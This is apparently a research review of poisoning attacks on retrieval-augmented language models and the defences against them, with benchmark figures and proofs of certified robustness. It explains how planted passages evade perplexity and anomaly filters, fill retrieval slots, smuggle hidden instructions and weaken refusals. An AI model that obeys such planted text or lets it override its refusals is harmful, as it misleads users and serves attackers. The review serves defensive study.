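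Few studies measure both retrieval and refusal. Research on rankings usually measures only whether a passage reaches the top results, while RAG-Safety-Bench and the study by Nawal and colleagues start with documents already supplied. *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (2025) is an exception. It mixed harmful and harmless passages in one collection and searched it with harmful requests. One retriever, LLM2Vec, selected the matching harmful passage for 61% of requests, and five retrievers returned some harmful passage for more than 90%. With such passages in the prompt, language models could answer the requests. A language model without safety training wrote the harmful passages, which ranked high because they were relevant to the requests.

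Tran and colleagues describe several attacks that optimise text both to be retrieved and to produce harmful answers. But the safety evaluations used readable documents, so they provide little evidence of how much a passage optimised only for ranking would weaken a refusal. If topic drift depends on a passage being recognisably about the subject, a meaningless string of words might reach the prompt but have little effect. A readable page on the subject could both rank high and weaken the refusal.

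## Which defences hold against an attacker who adapts

A readable page that ranks high and weakens a language model's refusal would pass any check for strange wording, and an attacker who knows about the check can write such a page on purpose. The most informative test of a defence is therefore an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. Adaptive attacks broke most of the image defences that Athalye and colleagues examined.

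An operator can defend the collection, the retriever, the shortlist of candidate passages or the generator. Defences at the first three are meant to keep planted text out of the prompt. Defences at the generator are meant to limit the damage from any that gets in.

### Controlling what enters the collection

Rewording adversarial text does not get an attacker past write control, such as a rule that every upload needs a named account or a review before indexing. The attacker needs another method, perhaps stealing an account.

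ANSSI's guide covers how a system accesses, selects and uses outside sources. The system needs separate defences for using them, because a site that an operator has rightly approved can still publish a bad page.

Removing a planted document also means finding and deleting every copy of it, not just the original file. Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, a Chinese-language blog post on data poisoning, tested this with an invented refund policy and a tampered version that allowed refunds for 180 days. After the tampered version was withdrawn at the source, all five test queries still retrieved it, because the search collection held its own copy and had not been rebuilt. The experiment is tiny, but the problem is general, because chunks, caches and index entries are all copies.

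A softer form of control is to rank trusted sources higher. Tran and colleagues describe RAGRank, which adds signals of a source's authority to the retrieval score. Suppose, in the company-fees example, that the system multiplies each similarity score by an invented trust weight:

| Passage | Similarity | Trust | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official fees page | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Accountant's guide | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
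| Planted passage | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Undated blog post | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

Without the weights, the top three would be the planted passage, the official page and the blog post, two of which give the wrong fee. The weights replace the blog post with the guide, so only one of the three is wrong. But the planted passage still reaches the prompt, and the weights would also penalise a correct page from an unknown site. An attacker can adapt by posting on a site the system trusts, such as Wikipedia or a popular forum.

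### Training the retriever on attacks

*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* tried adversarial training on the retriever SimLM. The team generated one adversarial document for each of 7,000 pairs of questions and matching documents from MS MARCO, then trained SimLM to score the adversarial documents low.

Attack success fell on all six datasets, but only by a relative 7.9% on average, enough to turn a 50% success rate into about 46%. Search quality rose by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the training did not harm ordinary search. The team calls the experiment preliminary, and 7,000 examples is a small number. But the test used the same attack method that had produced the training examples, which is the easiest case for the defence. A different method might exploit weaknesses that the training did not address.

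Tran and colleagues list other ways to train a retriever to be robust, such as using misleading but plausible documents as examples of wrong answers or adding misspellings. Training on misspellings mainly helps with untidy queries and documents, which is a different problem from planted text.

### Filters for unusual text

Optimised passages often look like nonsense, and perplexity turns that impression into a number. A language model reads the passage and estimates, for each token, how likely it was to come next. If these probabilities are P₁ to Pₙ, then

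perplexity = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(−1/n)

For a text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. If the last token were a thousand times less likely, the perplexity would be 100. A filter removes passages whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

Perplexity filtering works well against older attacks. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* compared documents made with HotFlip, an older attack, with documents made with its own method. On questions from the forum Quora, average perplexity was about 59,500 for HotFlip and 460 for the newer method. On financial questions, it was about 6,100 and 160. A filter could easily separate the HotFlip documents from the genuine top-ranked ones, but the newer documents were hard to separate and about as successful at misleading the search. They still made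 no sense to a reader, since low perplexity shows only that a text statistically resembles ordinary language.

A strict threshold may also remove genuine documents that users need, because a language model can assign low probability to tables, part numbers and program code. The filter does not protect against false articles written in fluent prose.

A second filter would discard passages whose vectors are longer than almost all genuine ones, because optimised passages have unusually long vectors on some dot-product retrievers. This would not help on a cosine retriever, where an adversarial passage can succeed without a long vector.

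Other filters examine single tokens. GMTP, as Tran and colleagues describe it, uses the retriever's gradients to find the tokens that contribute most to a passage's similarity score. It then hides those tokens and uses another language model to estimate how plausible they are in that position. On a genuine page about company fees, the word "fee" probably contributes much of the score and is easy to guess from the surrounding sentence. In an optimised passage, the tokens that contribute most are often out of place.

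A related defence drops passages that receive an abnormal share of the generator's attention. When only one retrieved passage contains the answer, this could remove that passage, since the generator should concentrate its attention there.

Some defences lower a passage's score instead of deleting it. *ProGRank* (2026) reorders the candidates with a score calculated from the retriever. It can use a substitute retriever if the deployed one is unavailable, which matters to operators who rent a closed embedding model.

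Ben-Tov and Sharif tested established defences, including a fluency check, and found that adapted versions of their adversarial passages could get past them. Such filters still require few resources and protect against careless attackers and copied attack text. However, their success rates against old attacks are weak evidence of how well they would stop an attacker who knows about them.

### Comparing passages with one another

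A planted passage usually contradicts the genuine ones, so another group of filters looks for passages that differ from the rest. Some compare embeddings and remove outliers. Others connect passages that agree in a graph, then keep the largest consistent group. These filters depend more on a passage's content than its style, so they can catch fluent false passages, provided that the planted passages are a minority.

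In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted PoisonedRAG passages for 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from HotpotQA, retrieved five passages per question with Contriever, and had Llama 3 8B write the answers. One detector judged the set of retrieved passages by statistics of their retrieval scores. They set its threshold to raise a false alarm on about 1% of clean searches.

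With one planted passage per question, the detector caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. With five, it caught none, because five planted passages can fill all five retrieval slots and leave no genuine passage to compare them with. The attacker only had to add four passages per question, without knowing anything about the detector or improving the wording.

### Voting with one passage at a time

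RobustRAG, which Tran and colleagues class as an isolation-based defence, has the model answer the question from each retrieved passage alone, then combines the answers. This is called isolate-then-aggregate. In the version that most comparisons use, the system collects keywords from the separate answers and builds the final answer from the keywords that appear in enough of them.

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, seven of which lead to the answer "£100" and three to "£13". An attacker's passage enters the top ten and pushes out a genuine one. In the worst case, the attacker's passage leads to "£13" and the genuine one led to "£100".

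| Passages replaced | Worst possible vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 3 | £100 |
| 1 | 6 to 4 | £100 |
| 2 | 5 to 5 | Tie |
| 3 | 4 to 6 | £13 |

If the leading answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, each replacement can narrow the gap by two. The leading answer is therefore safe from *t* replacements as long as

t < (a − b) / 2

Here (7 − 3) / 2 = 2, so the answer survives one replaced passage whatever that passage contains. This is certified robustness, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. A certificate is stronger than a test because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Planted text has no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes, but isolation allows a proof based on the number of passages the attacker controls.

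The proof depends on three assumptions. The model must answer from each passage separately, because one planted passage read alongside the others could affect every vote. It must also give the same answer each time it reads the same passage. The number of planted passages in the results must stay within the limit, which the voting does not enforce. Even when these assumptions hold, the certificate only protects whichever answer would win without an attack, so if seven of the ten genuine passages repeat an outdated fee, it protects that fee.

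A lead of 7 to 3 may also be rare. For most Natural Questions queries in the benchmark of 13 attacks, only one of the first five results was a correct passage. If that passage gives one vote and the other four produce "I don't know", the lead is 1 to 0 and the formula allows no replacements. Isolation also makes it hard to answer questions that require combining two passages, because no single vote contains the whole answer.

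### A bound on embeddings

Asking the model once per passage is slow. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the majority principle to embeddings instead of answers. The system retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible groups of three, and represents each group by joining its three embeddings. For each group, it finds the smallest angle within which more than half of all the groups lie, and it selects the group with the smallest such angle. It then averages the three passages in that group, giving more weight to those closer to the question, and passes the result to the generator.

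The method assumes that groups free of planted text are in the majority. With K retrieved passages, groups of n and ε planted passages, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from K. One planted passage among eight leaves C(7, 3) = 35 clean groups out of 56, which is a majority. Two leave only 20, and the condition fails. Retrieving 12 passages makes room for two planted ones, and 16 for three. That is a tighter limit than a simple majority of passages, because one planted passage spoils every group it belongs to.

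In tests on MS MARCO with the model Vicuna-7B, 20% of the retrieved texts were poisoned. PRA-RAG reduced the attack's success rate from 33% of questions to 1% and raised accuracy under attack from 35% to 68%. These are good results, but the proof does not guarantee them. A fifth of eight passages is 1.6, so any question with two planted passages did not meet the proof's majority condition.

The proof also covers less than the attack figures might suggest. It limits how far planted text can move the averaged embedding, but does not directly limit the effect on the answer. Across the attacks, datasets and models in the main experiments, the average certified limit was between 0.84 and 2.34 radians, or about 48° to 134°. Two texts with embeddings at 90° to each other are already unrelated by cosine similarity, so the larger limits rule out very little. Tan and colleagues also assume that genuine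 and planted texts lie apart in the embedding space when they argue that the central group is itself clean, and an attacker would try to violate that assumption.

### What the defences cost in accuracy

The same paper ran several defences against the same PoisonedRAG texts. These are the results for Vicuna-7B on Natural Questions:

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Attack success |
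|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 31% | 45% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 48% | 40% | 8% |
| InstructRAG | 33% | 10% | 11% |
| Astute RAG | 50% | 44% | 19% |
| TrustRAG | 51% | 49% | 6% |
| RAGForensics | 60% | 58% | 3% |
| PRA-RAG | 53% | 49% | 1% |

Every defence reduced attack success by more than half but also lowered accuracy when there was no attack, by between 7 points (RAGForensics) and 34 points (InstructRAG). Attacks are rare in most systems, so users would notice the lost accuracy far more often than they would benefit from the protection. PRA-RAG had the lowest attack success but not the highest accuracy.

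How much a defence reduces accuracy depends on the generator. On Mistral-7B, RobustRAG and TrustRAG slightly improved accuracy on clean Natural Questions. On HotpotQA with the same model, PRA-RAG held attack success to 3% but answered only 37% of questions correctly under attack. With RobustRAG, 56% of answers were correct, but 24% of attacks succeeded. The choice between them depends on whether an operator cares more about never repeating a planted claim or about giving useful answers.

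The defences also differed in speed. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, InstructRAG about 7, and RobustRAG 26 to 27. Astute RAG, which weighs the documents against what the model learned in training, took 14 to 17.

### Attacks prevented and attacks introduced

Attack success rates hide another kind of cost. A defence can block the attacker's answer on some questions and bring it about on others where the undefended system had been right. Dahal and Xiong therefore ran each question with and without the defence and calculated

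net reduction = share prevented − share introduced

TrustRAG filters the retrieved passages and then uses the model's own knowledge to settle conflicts between them. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question, it appeared to prevent 20 successful attacks out of 100 but introduce 20 others, so the total did not change.

That count treated any answer containing the attacker's words as a successful attack. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 cases, they confirmed 16 of the preventions but only six of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the model had mentioned the false claim to question or reject it. By their hand count, the net reduction was 10 points.

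GPT-4o-mini then judged which answers endorsed the false claim. The table compares TrustRAG with keyword voting adapted from RobustRAG and with a simple prompt telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence.

| Dataset and planted passages | TrustRAG | Keyword voting | Cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one | 11–12% | 38% | 66% |
| HotpotQA, five | 10–11% | 71% | 93% |
| Natural Questions, one | 9% | 23% | 64% |
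| Natural Questions, five | 3% | 57% | 91% |

TrustRAG has a range in two rows because each comparison used only the questions where the judge reached a clear verdict for both defences. Keyword voting failed on most questions once there were five planted passages. This is expected from its assumptions, since five planted passages can fill all five results and leave no genuine votes.

The cautionary prompt made the model more likely to endorse the false claim. On the full set of questions with one planted passage, endorsement rose from 35% without a defence to 61% with the prompt on HotpotQA, and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. The prompt warned that some evidence was unreliable but did not identify which passages, and it may have led the model to distrust genuine ones.

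TrustRAG withstood five planted passages, probably because it can fall back on what the model learned in training, which suits Wikipedia questions. Tan and colleagues point out that such defences are weaker when the model has learned little about the subject, and many operators use retrieval because the model lacks the information. A model trained before February 2026 would not have learned the current UK company fee, and might reject the official page because it contradicts the training data.

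*ShieldRAG* (November 2026) also looks for outside confirmation. It filters the retrieved documents, drafts candidate answers from those that remain, searches for new evidence on each candidate, and combines that evidence with the model's own knowledge. The team reports competitive results against several attacks at once and against attacks that took account of the filter. It is one of the few recent defences tested against an adapted attack in their first publication. It leaves two attackers to future work, one who adjusts the text after seeing the system's final answers and one who also plants text for the confirming searches. The first is quite realistic, since anyone can read a public chatbot's final answers.

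### Instructions, training and tracing

Hidden instructions need a different defence than false claims do, because a model can in principle learn to treat retrieved text as data and never as instructions. Operators can also strip hidden text from web pages before indexing them. TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the retrieved text, and flags cases where the model seems to have switched to a new task.

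The best recent measurement of how well models separate instructions from data is the public competition on indirect prompt injection, in which between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The competition tested whole models, so its results don't isolate how much of the resistance came from this separation. Separation also doesn't protect against the blog post with the £13 fee, because the post contains no instruction.

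Developers can also train the generator on bad retrieval. Tran and colleagues describe training with irrelevant, misleading and counterfactual documents, and training that rewards a model for correctly choosing between a document and its own memory. InstructRAG, a method of this kind, teaches a model to explain how the documents support an answer. The comparison above used a version that puts worked examples in the prompt instead of retraining the model. Attack success fell from 45% to 11%, but accuracy under attack also fell, from 31% to 10%, so most of the answers that escaped the attack were still useless. Retraining the model might work better than adding examples to the prompt.

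These methods are designed to produce correct answers. To protect refusals, a developer needs training examples that pair harmful requests with documents. No published comparison isolates the effect of such training. The closest evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used documents well and still rarely gave unsafe answers.

After a bad answer, an operator can trace which passages produced it, for instance by removing passages and checking whether the answer changes. RAGForensics has a language model judge the retrieved texts over several rounds. In tests by Tan and colleagues, it left attack success at 3% to 10% across two generators and three datasets. This is the best measurement of tracing covered here, but the tests used it as a filter against known attacks, not to investigate a complaint.

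Tracing is harder when two planted passages would each produce the false answer alone. Removing either one changes nothing, so a test that removes one passage at a time misses both. Tracing is also harder when a planted passage works only in combination with a genuine one, as in Dahal and Xiong's split-knowledge attack. Removing either passage then makes the false answer disappear, so a careless investigator could delete the genuine one.

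Tracing also depends on someone noticing the bad answer, and Tran and colleagues describe these methods as still largely diagnostic. Good records of where each passage came from make them more useful.

### The defences compared

The accuracy figures in this table are percentage-point changes on clean collections, across the two generators and three datasets that Tan and colleagues used. The last column describes the published tests discussed above.

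| Defence | What has to be true | Accuracy without attack | Computing cost | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write control | The attacker cannot add text | Loses whatever excluded sources knew | Very low | Better wording does not help |
| Adversarial training of the retriever | New attacks resemble the training examples | Search quality unchanged | Extra training | Same attack method only |
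| Perplexity filter | Planted text looks improbable | Can lose unusual genuine text | One reading per passage | Bypassed |
| RobustRAG | Few planted passages, clear genuine majority | −19 to +6 | 26–27 seconds per question | Proof covers any wording within the limit |
| TrustRAG | The model knows the subject | −19 to +9 | Extra model calls | Known attacks only |
| PRA-RAG | Most groups contain no planted text | −14 to −1 | About 6 seconds per question | Known attacks; proof covers embeddings only |
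| RAGForensics | A model can recognise planted text | −20 to +4 | Several rounds of judging | Known attacks only |

Write control and voting depend least on how the attacker's text is worded, but both fail when the attacker can plant enough of it, which takes no skill in optimisation. Perplexity filters depend most on wording. They take little compute and need no control over sources, but an attacker can defeat them with a better-written passage.

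### Which layer should carry the defence

Operators can combine layers, but this may help little if the layers miss the same passages. If two filters each miss 10% of planted passages, only 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when the misses are identical. A fluent false article can pass a perplexity filter, a token filter and a reranker because nothing in its wording is unusual. *RAGuard* (2026), which proposes a layered defence, acknowledges that added robustness "shifts, rather than ends" the contest with attackers.

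Layers of defence combine better when they rely on different facts. Voting needs a limit on the number of planted passages, and a record of sources can supply one. If a system takes at most one passage from each source, an attacker who controls one source gets one vote, however many pages that source publishes. In the 7-to-3 example, the official fee would then win. Provenance therefore matters even when an operator can't keep bad text out, because the operator can use it to limit how much of the prompt one attacker can fill. This supports the view that control over the collection comes first, though its defenders usually give a different reason.

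The argument is strongest for a company's own files, where each document belongs to a known account. On the open web, one person can run many sites, and a search service would have to judge which of them are independent. Defence there depends more on the generator, and there is little evidence that generators resist attacks well on unfamiliar subjects.

Better retrievers would help most against optimised nonsense, the attack outsiders seem least likely to use. A 7.9% relative reduction is too small to justify relying on adversarial training yet, although nobody has tried the training at full scale with attacks designed for the retrained model.

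Write control, voting and consistency checks all target text that an attacker planted, but most of the unsafe answers that An and colleagues recorded followed accurate, harmless documents. The developer of the generator is therefore responsible for protecting refusals in those cases.
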